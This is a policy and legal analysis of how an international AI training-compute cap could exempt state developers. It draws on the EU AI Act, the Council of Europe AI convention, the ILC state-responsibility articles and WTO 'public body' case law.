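# Exempting AI models by who trains them: the unstable line between state and private developers

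## What an exemption based on ownership is

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how large a model anyone may train. Governments negotiating it will probably want to exempt some work, above all work for their armed forces and intelligence services. They could use an owner-based exemption, a clause that frees a model or a training run from the agreement's limits because of who develops it. "Owner" is shorthand here, because the exemption may depend on who holds shares in the developer, who funds it, or whether it works under a government contract or orders from a ministry. Whatever the wording, the parties need a test that separates state developers from private ones, and many developers are hard to classify. Companies take government investment and contracts, and publicly funded institutes borrow hardware from companies.

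### Limits on training

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A computer sets these numbers by starting from more or less random values and adjusting them repeatedly as it processes text, images or other data. This computation is called a training run, as is a later computation that substantially changes an existing model. The developer is the person or body that an agreement treats as having trained the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

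The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOPs (one FLOP is one operation). Recent proposals and laws use numbers like 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 50,000 such chips working together without pause would need about 23 days. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

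The case for regulating training is that it determines what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues point out that every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, and that no single application reveals them all. A limit on training therefore takes effect before anyone has used the model. This makes exemptions based on purpose hard to verify, because during training a developer can state a purpose but an inspector cannot yet see how the model is used.

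A state might accept such a limit but still want an exemption for the sake of secrecy, since declarations and inspections show rivals what its military is working on. Even a civil register of models carries some of this risk, according to Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with sponsorship from the company PrimerAI. A hostile reader could use the register to learn about the commercial models that underlie defence tools. Governments also fear losing capability, particularly if they expect a rival to cheat. Cheverton nonetheless advises defence ministries not to rely on exemptions. In her view, the boundaries are "porous" at best when the technology is dual-use (fit for both civil and military purposes), and rules on general-purpose systems will affect what an army can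 buy even if the army itself is exempt.

An obvious objection to all such exemptions is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a ministry develops it. Defenders can reply that ministries have chains of command and guarded buildings, or that the major powers will not sign an agreement without an exemption. Even if the defenders are right that there should be an exemption, where to draw its boundary remains a separate problem.

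### Owner, use and facility

An owner-based exemption has two main alternatives. A use-based exemption applies to a model or system because of what it is used for, such as military purposes. A facility-based exemption applies to a computation because of where it runs, such as in a data centre on an agreed list of government sites.

Suppose a defence ministry hires a company to train a general-purpose model on the ministry's own computers, and a year later the company sells the same model to hospitals. A facility-based exemption covers the training run, and the later sale doesn't change that. A use-based exemption covers the model until the hospitals get it. An owner-based exemption applies only if the company counted as part of the state when it trained the model, which can be the subject of a long legal dispute.

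Exemptions based on use suit rules about products, because a regulator can withdraw a product from civilian customers or make its supplier comply from then on. They are a poor fit for limits on training, because by the time hospitals buy the model, the training is over and cannot be undone. The developer exists before training begins and usually has a legal form, accounts and a registered address. This is the main reason negotiators might choose a test based on ownership despite its difficulties.

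### The European Union's exclusion by purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains an exclusion based on use rather than ownership. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it treats a ministry and a private contractor the same. A parallel sentence excludes systems that never enter the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, kept both sentences in Article 2.

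This wording was not written for a limit on training. It covers AI systems and does not mention models, although paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article mention both. Paragraph 8 also excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. This wording therefore gives little guidance on whether a training run in progress is military.

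The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrow. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that a system serving both an intelligence agency and the police must comply with the Act. Vogiatzoglou notes that security agencies may lack the money and capacity to build such systems without industry, so a supplier with both kinds of customer would need at least two systems, one that complies and one that does not. She doubts that building a separate system just to escape the Act would be worth the expense.

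That reassurance does not apply to a cap on training. Complying with the AI Act takes money and paperwork, and few developers will build a second product to avoid that. An exemption from a cap would let a developer train a larger model than it otherwise could, however much it spent, so a separate military version might be well worth paying for.

Purpose is also hard to establish in advance. According to Vogiatzoglou, the EU's Court of Justice tried to distinguish national security from public security in its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, although both involve threats such as terrorism. For the Court, a threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security deals with more general and permanent risks. She observes that no one can apply this distinction when producing a system and placing it on the market.

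The same ruling contains something close to an owner-based line. The Court held that the national security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity, with no private actor involved. Member states then tried to bring private actors back under the exception, first in a draft privacy regulation in 2021 and then in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks the result arguably contradicts the Court's case law, and a later ruling may narrow it. Governments have a clear reason to want private actors covered, since an exemption that ends as soon as a company takes part is of little use to agencies that depend on industry.

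### The Council of Europe's line between public and private

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a party's duties depend on who carries out the AI activity. Each party must apply the convention to AI activities of "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". It must also address the risks created by other private actors, but it may choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to them and "taking other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

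An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) explains the treaty's terms, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A public authority is any public-law body, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, or any private person who exercises official powers. Private actors act on an authority's behalf when it delegates its responsibilities to them or directs them to act. The report gives work under a government contract as an example.

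So the line between public and private depends on what a company is doing, not on who owns it. A company with no state shareholders is on the public side while it carries out a government contract and on the private side while it serves other customers. This is sensible for a firm that processes benefit claims for a city. It is less helpful for a frontier training run, because one run can produce the model that the firm supplies to the ministry and to everybody else, and the report's commentary on Article 3 has no rule for dividing the run. The phrase also resembles the general rules of attribution, by which international law treats someone's conduct as the conduct of a state.

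The drafters dropped this distinction for security, however. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whatever type of entity carries them out, according to the explanatory report. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. "Related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", though the report narrows it somewhat by keeping dual-use systems covered insofar as they are meant for other purposes. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, call this a blanket exemption that states could use to avoid their human rights obligations. They are equally critical of Article 3(3), which excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

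The public-private line could have been much sharper. In mid-2023 the United States proposed that the convention should cover only AI activity by a state or on its behalf, and that each state could then declare how far it would also apply to private companies in its jurisdiction. Treaties more often bind everyone and let a state opt out of particular parts. Under the American draft, a government that made no declaration would have kept its companies outside the convention and avoided the embarrassment of asking for an exception.

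The negotiators' motives were partly domestic. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) found in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that US officials did not want to get ahead of Congress while it was still debating regulation, and saw public uses of AI as the most feasible basis for consensus. In the final round of talks, the United States was still trying to keep private companies out of the treaty, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. The compromise was a duty to "address" private risks by a method of each state's own choosing.

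States have used that freedom in different ways. According to declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and by late October it was the only one of 21 signatories to have done so. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and no one has yet had to apply its line between state and private actors to a disputed case.

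The convention shows that an owner-based line can favour either side. Its drafters placed the stricter duties on the state, as one might expect in a human rights treaty, and the American proposal would have left companies with no duties at all unless their governments chose to include them. A cap on private training with an exemption for state developers would do the opposite. (Some treaty proposals would exempt a single international project instead.) The same company would therefore gain from claiming to work for itself under the convention, but from claiming to work for the government under the cap. A definition that has caused no trouble under one rule may break down under the other, because companies would have a motive to stretch it in the opposite direction.

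### What a workable test needs

An owner-based exemption in a training agreement needs a test that meets four requirements:

1. The parties can decide the answer from available facts.
2. The answer stays the same during a training run.
3. Other parties can check it.
4. It is costly to manipulate.

Someone can look up what percentage of a developer's shares the state owns, but two honest officials with the same file could disagree about whether the developer has "close ties to the government". Even when the answer is a matter of fact, the developer's own government may be the only one able to look it up, as with a classified contract. This is likely to happen, since the exemption exists for work that states prefer to hide. It is therefore a separate requirement that other parties can check the answer.

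Stability matters because a large training run takes weeks or months, and in that time a government can buy shares, a contract can expire, and engineers can move the work to another data centre. If a developer starts the run as a state body and ends it as a private one, the parties have to decide whether the finished model breaks the cap. Fixing the developer's status on the starting date would formally settle the matter, but developers could then arrange to look like state bodies on that date.

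A developer has reason to manipulate its ownership if doing so costs less than the exemption is worth, and for a frontier model the exemption may be worth an enormous amount. Selling a few shares to a ministry is cheap in comparison. The other parties cannot count on the developer's home government to object, since it may want the larger model as much as the developer does. The requirements conflict here because formal facts such as shareholdings are the easiest to check but often the easiest to rearrange, while real control over a developer's decisions is harder to fake but much harder for an outsider to see.

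### Company A and Institute B

Two invented developers will serve as test cases. Suppose an agreement caps non-state training runs at 10^26 FLOP and leaves state runs free.

Company A is a private company in which the government holds a 5% stake. Government contracts bring in 8% of its revenue. It plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP and will do 40% of it on a government-owned cluster, a large group of linked computers that work on one task.

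Institute B is a non-profit. It gets 70% of its budget from public funds, and a private partner supplies 60% of the computing capacity it uses to train models.

Company A's run is ten times the cap. It uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP on the government's cluster and 6 × 10^26 elsewhere, so each part exceeds the cap by itself. A facility-based exemption that freed only the government's part would still leave the company at six times the cap, so the run is lawful only if all of it counts as the state's. The AI Act's exclusive-purpose test would probably not help either, because 92% of the company's revenue comes from other sources and it presumably wants to sell the new model to those customers too. Under the convention's wording, the outcome would depend on whether the run was part of the work the government was paying for, and Company A and its government would write the contract that decided this.

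Institute B looks like a state body because of its funding, but its machines make it look private. The Court of Justice's standard of purely governmental activity would exclude it because of its private partner. A test based on shareholding would not settle its status, because a non-profit ordinarily has no shareholders.

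## When international law treats a private developer's conduct as the state's

International law already has rules for deciding when someone's conduct counts as a state's, and negotiators might want to copy them into an exemption. The standard version is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission (ILC) is a group of legal experts who codify international law for the United Nations. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

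Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Private conduct is not normally attributable to the state, even if the company is registered there. It must fit one of the grounds for attribution listed in the Articles, unless states have agreed on a special rule. The ILC notes that it wrote these rules to assign responsibility, not for other purposes that might require a definition of the state. Exempting a developer from a training cap is one such purpose.

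### State organs and delegated authority

The simplest basis for attribution is Article 4, under which anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, armies, courts and town councils, and their commercial activities count too. If an army laboratory trains a model, the training is the state's conduct even if the army later sells access to the model. The ILC treats a body as an organ if the state's own law calls it one, but a state cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one.

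Company A is not a state organ, because a 5% shareholding and a few government contracts do not make a private company part of the government. Institute B could be one, depending on what powers the law gives it and how it relates to the rest of the government. Its budget does not decide the question, and an independent foundation that depends on public grants would probably not qualify. The institute's separate legal form does not decide it either, since ministries and state commissions often have their own legal personality and accounts.

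Article 5 extends attribution to bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". A private security firm that guards convicted prisoners is one example. The body must also be acting in that capacity at the time. When a railway company has police powers, its arrests are acts of the state and its ticket sales are not. The ILC expressly says that the state's share in a body's capital is not decisive. It looks instead at the content of the powers, how and why the law confers them, and how far the body is accountable to the government for using them. (The World Trade Organization's test for a "public body" drew on this article.)

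Training a model is hard to describe as an exercise of governmental authority. It is more like buying rolling stock than making an arrest, even if the police will one day use the model. A company with a government licence for a frontier training run would still be a private developer, because the law must authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, and permission under general regulation is not enough.

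Company A fails this test, and Institute B probably does too, because it has public money but, as far as anyone knows, no public powers. The ILC cites a tribunal's decision that an Iranian charitable foundation was a public entity, but the state had set up and closely controlled that foundation, and its powers included identifying property for seizure. If a law gave Institute B the task of building a model for the civil service, its conduct could more plausibly be treated as the state's, though only for that model.

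### Instructions and control

Most arguments about private developers would depend on Article 8. It covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct. Any one of the three is enough, and an instructed activity need not be governmental. Instructions are relatively easy to understand, but international judges have disagreed about how much control is enough, in cases that all come from wars.

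In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, ruled in *Nicaragua* on American support for the contras, armed groups fighting the Nicaraguan government. It attributed some operations to the United States and not others. It treated the laying of mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports in early 1984 as the conduct of the United States. President Reagan had authorised the mining, and people in the pay of a US agency carried it out on the agency's instructions and under the supervision of American agents. The court also attributed to the United States several attacks on oil installations and a naval base, which Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) operatives carried out with speedboats and helicopters from a CIA mother ship.

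The Court did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, although it found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised their main force. By press accounts, the contras grew from about 500 men at the end of 1981 to 12,000 two years later. The Court first considered whether they depended so completely on the United States that they were equivalent to a state organ. The evidence did not show this, partly because the contras seem to have kept fighting after Congress ended military aid in 1984. For the particular killings and kidnappings in its complaint, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. Even choosing targets and planning the whole campaign was not enough, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American control.

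The *Tadić* case produced a looser test in 1999. Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb on trial at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* reports that after the 1992 takeover of Prijedor and the attack on the town of Kozarac, non-Serb civilians ended up in several prison facilities. Some of the charges applied only in an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting for Yugoslavia. They held that "overall control" was enough. A state has overall control when it pays for and equips an armed force and also helps plan and supervise its operations, even if it does not order each one.

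The judges distinguished organised groups from individuals because a group has a chain of command and rules to which its members normally conform, so a state that controls the group as a whole need not instruct each member (*Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor). In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the tribunal treated the continuity between the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies as decisive. The Bosnian Serb army had been part of the Yugoslav army until May 1992, when Belgrade split it off under a new name. Its command structure and aims remained much the same, and Belgrade kept paying its officers. The judges concluded that the reorganisation was meant to look like compliance with international demands.

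The ICJ kept the effective control test in 2007, in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (*Bosnian Genocide*). Bosnia had sued Serbia partly over the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had financed the Bosnian Serbs and paid some of their officers. But the Court found every indication that Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the killings without prior agreement with Serbia, as Crimes of War (2007) reported. Under the effective control test, the genocide was therefore not Serbia's act. Serbia had still broken its duty to prevent the genocide, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) explain in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*.

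The Court gave two reasons for rejecting overall control as a test of state responsibility. The tribunal had been trying an individual and did not need to rule on the responsibility of states, and the looser test would make states answer for conduct only remotely connected with them. Cassese (2007), who had been one of the judges in *Tadić*, disagreed in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment on Genocide in Bosnia*. He replied that the tribunal had deliberately relied on the general law of state responsibility because the laws of war had no test of their own. But a dispute under a training agreement would be between states, so the ICJ's view would probably carry more weight.

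A government has effective control over a training run only if it directs the run itself, for example by deciding that it should happen and how large it should be. Company A's case falls far short of this. Its ties to the government are much weaker than the contras' ties to the United States, and lending it computers resembles supplying equipment, which was not enough in *Nicaragua*. The government could threaten to withdraw the cluster and so stop 40% of the run. But the Court treated a similar threat, the ending of aid, as only a potential for control, and required evidence that the United States had used it.

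Institute B's 70% public funding is also insufficient by itself. If officials helped to plan and supervise its work, a court that accepted *Tadić* might find overall control. The tribunal was discussing armed groups, though, and it is unclear whether its reasoning extends to research institutes, although they too have hierarchies. If officials decided on each large run, effective control would be plausible as well. The private partner's computers would not prevent this, because the test under Article 8 is whether the state controls the conduct. That test is easier to meet than the EU Court of Justice's standard of purely governmental activity.

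### Ownership is not enough

State ownership doesn't by itself make a company's conduct the state's. Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, quotes a UN definition of state-owned enterprises as commercial entities in which the government has a controlling interest, which can be a significant minority stake. In its commentary on Article 8, the ILC starts from the principle that companies are generally separate in law, so a company's acts are presumptively its own even if the state owns it or created it by statute.

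The ILC's examples come from the tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States after the 1979 revolution. In one case, an Iranian state-owned oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nothing proved that the government had used its ownership of the company to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because the government had used its shareholding or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

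An owner-based exemption that borrowed the rules of attribution unchanged would not really depend on ownership. A developer owned entirely by the state would count as private if it trained a chatbot for its own commercial reasons. Company A, with its 5% state shareholding, would count as a state developer if it carried out a training run on a ministry's instructions.

A developer's status could also change from one project to the next, because control must relate to the particular conduct. Company A could be a state actor when it trains a model for the defence ministry in spring and a private one when it trains another for its own customers in autumn. In an early International Law Commission debate, one speaker cited a similar view from the UN Legal Counsel, that a public corporation sometimes acts as the state's agent and sometimes as a private company.

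This is sensible for most purposes, but a training run produces a model that can be used after the run ends. If the ministry's contract lets Company A keep a copy of the spring model, the company will have a model it could not lawfully have trained for itself. It could then adapt that model for its customers in a much smaller run, below the cap. The rules of attribution determine only whose conduct the training was, so they don't settle who may keep the model.

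A single run can also be mixed. Suppose the ministry orders a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the company continues to 10^27 to get a better commercial product. When people exceed a state's instructions, the ILC would consider whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Doubling the run for commercial reasons seems to go clearly beyond it. However, the ILC also holds that conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable to the state even if those involved ignore particular instructions, so the company could argue that the ministry was supervising throughout.

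Recent scholarship on AI deals mostly with responsibility for harm. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) both conclude that when a state organ, such as a military cyber command, uses an autonomous system, Article 4 is enough to attribute the conduct to the state. Article 8 applies only when the state acts through someone else. The same reasoning would cover a ministry that trained a model with its own staff, but not one that hired a company. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers development and acquisition, where the issue is a state's failure to ensure that its systems comply with international law. All three papers treat the state as a potential wrongdoer, and none involves a party seeking an exemption.

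### Adopting a training run afterwards

Under Article 11, conduct that was private when it happened can become the state's if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The best-known example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the militants' initial seizure to Iran, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It found that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to continue it.

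According to the ILC, to adopt a private developer's conduct, a state must clearly accept it as its own, in words or by its behaviour. Approval alone is not normally enough. If the state accepts the conduct without reservations, there is good reason to give the adoption retroactive effect. A state may also adopt only part of the conduct.

This would badly undermine the cap if an exemption allowed it. Company A could train its model at ten times the cap, and if other governments discovered the run, its own government could adopt it. The government could even adopt only the part that took place on its own cluster. Institute B could benefit in the same way, and so could a developer with no previous connection to the state. Other parties could not say that a completed run had broken the cap until they saw whether a government would claim it.

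### When states want attribution

Article 11 is dangerous here because, like the rules as a whole, it is based on the assumption that adopting someone's conduct is a burden. The rules exist to establish who is responsible for a breach, and a state accused of one usually has good reason to deny involvement. In May 1984, for example, President Reagan said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. A former leader of the main contra force stated in an affidavit that the CIA had told the force to claim responsibility for several attacks carried out by CIA operatives.

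The safeguards in the Articles are therefore meant to stop states from denying responsibility. A state cannot avoid responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal entities, and under Article 7 it also answers for officials who exceed their authority. There was little need to guard against governments falsely claiming private conduct as their own, because the claim would only have brought them blame.

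An exemption for state developers reverses these incentives, and the safeguards then work in the developer's favour. If an army laboratory trained a far larger model than its minister had authorised, Article 7 would still attribute the run to the state, which would make it exempt. Cassese's broader test for control would close gaps in responsibility, but if an exemption used it, more developers would be free of the cap.

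One might reply that effective control is a demanding standard, and that it keeps Company A out. So it does, at present. But it is demanding mainly because an outsider has to prove what a secretive government did. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ had to piece together press reports, an affidavit and excerpts from what was said to be a classified CIA memorandum. A government seeking an exemption would simply produce the signed instructions. Each route has a step that a willing government could take:

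| Route | What the government would do | When | What other parties might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Make the developer a state organ by law | Before the run | A published law |
| Article 5 | Delegate a public function by law and argue that it includes the training | Before the run | A published law, with room for dispute about its scope |
| Article 8 | Instruct the developer to carry out the run | Before or during the run | Perhaps only a classified contract |
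| Article 11 | Adopt the run as its own | After the run | A public statement |

Article 8 offers one safeguard, because the developer must "in fact" be acting on the state's instructions. If Company A had already planned the run and the ministry merely restated the plan in an official letter, a tribunal could refuse to treat the letter as an instruction. To do so, it would have to decide what the company would have done without the letter, relying on evidence from the company and the government.

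A government that claims a private developer's training run as an act of the state may also be held responsible for it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that human rights law binds states but does not directly bind private AI developers, so claiming the run could bring duties that the company alone would not have had. The added legal risk is probably small, though, because training may injure nobody, and attributing it to a state does not automatically make the state responsible for what customers later do with the model.

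Some areas of law already deal with bodies that want to count as part of the state. One is state immunity, which protects states from lawsuits in each other's courts and which a state-owned company may well claim when sued abroad. An ILC working group examined what should count as the state for this purpose in *Jurisdictional immunities of States and their property* (1999). Under the UN convention that followed in 2004, a state agency counts only insofar as it is entitled to perform sovereign acts and is performing them, and commercial transactions generally get no immunity. Under the responsibility rule in Article 4, by contrast, it doesn't matter whether an organ's conduct is commercial. Drafters of an exemption would do better to start from the law of immunity than from the law of responsibility. A commercial exception would probably apply to Company A.

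### Writing a special rule

The parties do not have to use the general rules. Under Article 55, those rules give way to special rules that states have agreed, and the ILC mentions that a treaty may define "the State" in its own way. Its example is the UN convention against torture, which covers torture only when a public official or someone acting in an official capacity inflicts it, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it. The ILC thinks this is probably narrower than ordinary attribution. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is broader, making states responsible for private activities in space as well as their own.

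The parties would have to be explicit, because a special rule displaces the general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or the parties clearly meant to exclude the general rule. If an agreement only exempted "training by a State", a government could argue that Articles 8 and 11 still applied. The parties could prevent governments from relying on Article 11 by requiring them to register exempt runs in advance. They could also define the state more broadly for breaches than for the exemption, so that a government remained responsible for a developer that was not close enough to it to be exempt.

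They would need rules on evidence too, because the ILC left questions of proof outside the Articles. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a guide from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), devotes a chapter to these questions. For a training exemption, the obvious rule is that a government that claims a training run as its own must prove it to the other parties. It would then have to show them the contract, the instructions and perhaps the computers, and many governments would want the exemption in order to avoid that disclosure.

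A special definition can therefore remove the worst loopholes, especially retroactive adoption. It is less effective against a government willing to change the facts to meet the definition. If the agreement required majority state ownership, the government could buy another 46% of Company A.

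## How trade law decides which companies belong to the state

Trade lawyers have argued for about two decades over which companies belong to the state, because the answer can decide whether cheap steel or a cheap loan counts as a subsidy. The World Trade Organization (WTO) considers whether a company has governmental authority, while the test in several newer trade agreements is how many of its shares, votes or board seats the state controls. Negotiators who wanted to exempt state developers from a training cap could use either test.

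### Why subsidy law needs the term "public body"

When a foreign government subsidises its exporters, the importing country may offset the subsidy with extra duties, called countervailing duties, according to the American Society of International Law. The importing country must first show that there was a subsidy. Under Article 1.1 of the WTO's subsidies agreement, a subsidy is usually a financial contribution by "a government or any public body" that benefits someone. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, uncollected tax or a supply of goods.

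State-owned companies often sell steel and ministries seldom do, so a rule that covered only ministries would miss a lot. Under a separate rule in the agreement, a private body's loans and sales count only if a government "entrusts or directs" it to act. The distinction mainly affects what the importing country has to prove. Every loan from a bank that is a public body is a financial contribution by the state, but if the bank is private, the importing country has to connect the government to the particular loan.

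An owner-based exemption could use the same distinction. The general rules of attribution apply to particular conduct, but the WTO's term classifies the entity, so a developer that qualified would normally keep its status from one training run to the next.

### From majority ownership to governmental authority

The leading case is the WTO's *United States* (2011), which lawyers call by its number, DS379. In the summer of 2007 the US Commerce Department began investigating four Chinese products: two kinds of steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres. It found that state-owned companies had subsidised the manufacturers by supplying them with steel, rubber and petrochemicals, and that state-owned banks had subsidised the tyre makers with loans. The countervailing duties on one kind of pipe ranged from about 30% to 617%.

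Commerce treated the suppliers as public bodies mainly because the Chinese government held most of their shares. It considered only ownership, whereas in some earlier investigations it had also considered government presence on the board, government control over activities, pursuit of government policies, and creation by statute.

A WTO dispute goes first to a panel, and the losing side may then appeal to the Appellate Body. The panel in DS379 agreed with the United States and took "public body" to mean "any entity controlled by a government". It thought ownership could be enough to prove control, and feared that governments would otherwise hide behind companies that were private in name only. Argentina, Australia and Canada supported this reading on appeal and Saudi Arabia opposed it, according to *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011).

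The Appellate Body reversed the panel in March 2011, holding that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". It reasoned partly that the agreement groups public bodies with governments and contrasts both with private bodies, so public bodies should share something essential with governments. The agreement also lets a public body direct a private one, which it could hardly do without some authority of its own. The judges found further support in Article 5 of the International Law Commission's Articles, which covers bodies that exercise governmental authority, but said their conclusion did not depend on it.

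On this reading, government control is not enough, and a majority shareholding does not prove control. An investigator has to examine the entity's main features and its relationship with the government, without giving undue weight to any one factor. This may be simple if a statute expressly gives the entity authority. Without such a statute, the investigator may infer authority from "meaningful control" if there are many formal signs of control and evidence that the government has used it.

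The Appellate Body was not persuaded by the panel's fear of evasion. It refused to interpret a treaty on the assumption that one party would try to evade it, and it noted that the rule on entrusting and directing private bodies already dealt with the problem. That reading is reasonable for a subsidies agreement that contains such a rule, but the drafters of a training cap would be unwise to rely on the same good faith and would have to write the safeguards into the text.

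### Why the banks qualified and the steel makers did not

The Chinese state owned most of both the banks and the industrial suppliers, yet the Appellate Body came to opposite conclusions about them. For the suppliers, Commerce had little evidence beyond shareholdings, so its findings broke WTO rules. For the banks it had much more, largely from an earlier investigation of Chinese paper:

- China's Commercial Banking Law told banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies".
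- The Bank of China's own share-offering document said that banks had to consider the government's macroeconomic policies when lending.
- A 2005 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, said that the government appointed the banks' chief executives and that the Communist Party had significant influence over the choice.
- An official in Tianjin confirmed that the city's commission for state assets supervised the banks.

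The Appellate Body let this finding stand but did not decide whether it would have reached the same conclusion itself. It was reviewing Commerce's reasoning, and another country's investigators might have decided differently about the same banks.

A law requiring AI developers to train models under the guidance of industrial policy would be the same kind of evidence as the banking law. It would probably not be enough alone, since the banks were also almost entirely state-owned. But a government that guided its whole AI industry could use such a law to argue that many of its developers were public bodies, and an exemption based on the WTO test would give it a reason to do so.

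### The later cases on India and China

In 2014 the Appellate Body applied the same test in a dispute over Indian steel (DS436). Commerce had classed the National Mineral Development Corporation, a state mining company that sold iron ore, as a public body. The Appellate Body held that a majority shareholding and government-appointed directors were not enough to make it one, according to *WTO upholds major claims of India in steel dispute appeal*, a note by the Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. Investigators also had to consider the company's legal and economic environment, according to a summary for METI, Japan's trade ministry.

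Another part of the case is closer to a government-backed training run. India had a fund that lent money to steel companies. One committee decided who got loans and on what terms, while a second signed the agreements and paid out the money. Commerce had classed only the first as a public body, and India argued that the loans came from the second. The panel disagreed because the first committee made the decisions. In the WTO's *Countervailing Measures on Certain Hot-Rolled Carbon Steel Flat Products from India* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that a government can transfer funds directly even when an intermediary handles them. By analogy, a training run might belong to the ministry that decided on it, even if a company's engineers did all the work.

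According to the WTO's *United States*, a panel report from DS437, China began this second, broader complaint in May 2012 and challenged a "rebuttable presumption" that majority ownership made a company a public body. Commerce later had to redo its findings and supported the new ones with the Public Bodies Memorandum, a general analysis of Chinese state companies. China objected again, arguing that investigators should connect each transaction to an identified government function. Under that test, a state steel maker would count as a public body only if selling the steel in question was itself part of governing.

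The Appellate Body rejected this in July 2019. According to a passage quoted by Third World Network, an advocacy group, the question was about the entity and its relationship with the government, and once an entity was a public body, its conduct was the state's. One judge agreed with this result in a separate opinion, in the WTO's *United States* (2019), which records that China had not shown that either the new findings or the memorandum broke the rules on public bodies.

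### Objections to the test

The United States complains that the 2011 test lets too many state companies escape, a danger the panel had also seen. A critique quoted by WITA, a Washington trade association, objects to the test on textual grounds, noting that dictionary definitions of "public" include simply belonging to the community, with no mention of authority. During DS379, Turkey argued that the test was ambiguous because political cultures differ about which functions are governmental.

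China argued that state companies would still be covered. If a government told a state steel maker to sell cheaply, the rule on entrusting and directing private bodies would apply. The United States replied that governments can give such orders in secret, and this seems to me the stronger point wherever governments are secretive.

The results since 2011 suggest that the test can be met. Commerce satisfied it for the banks at the first attempt and for state companies in DS437 at the second. After the 2019 ruling, the US trade representative's *Statement on WTO Appellate Report on China Countervailing Duties* (2019) said that the United States had proved its case about Chinese state companies, though it attacked the ruling on other grounds. But DS437 had by then lasted more than seven years, and the parties to a training agreement could not wait that long to learn whether a run was exempt.

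The United States also accused the Appellate Body of adding to WTO members' obligations without their consent, including in subsidy cases. Some WTO members and scholars defended its work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The United States blocked new appointments, and the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not.

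As a result, no court can now settle the meaning of "public body" for all WTO members. Panels still apply the old criteria. In DS616, a later dispute over European duties on Indonesian steel, the panel considered ownership, "formal indicia" of control and the regulatory framework. An agreement on AI training with a similar test would also need a working tribunal, because without one each government would classify its own developers.

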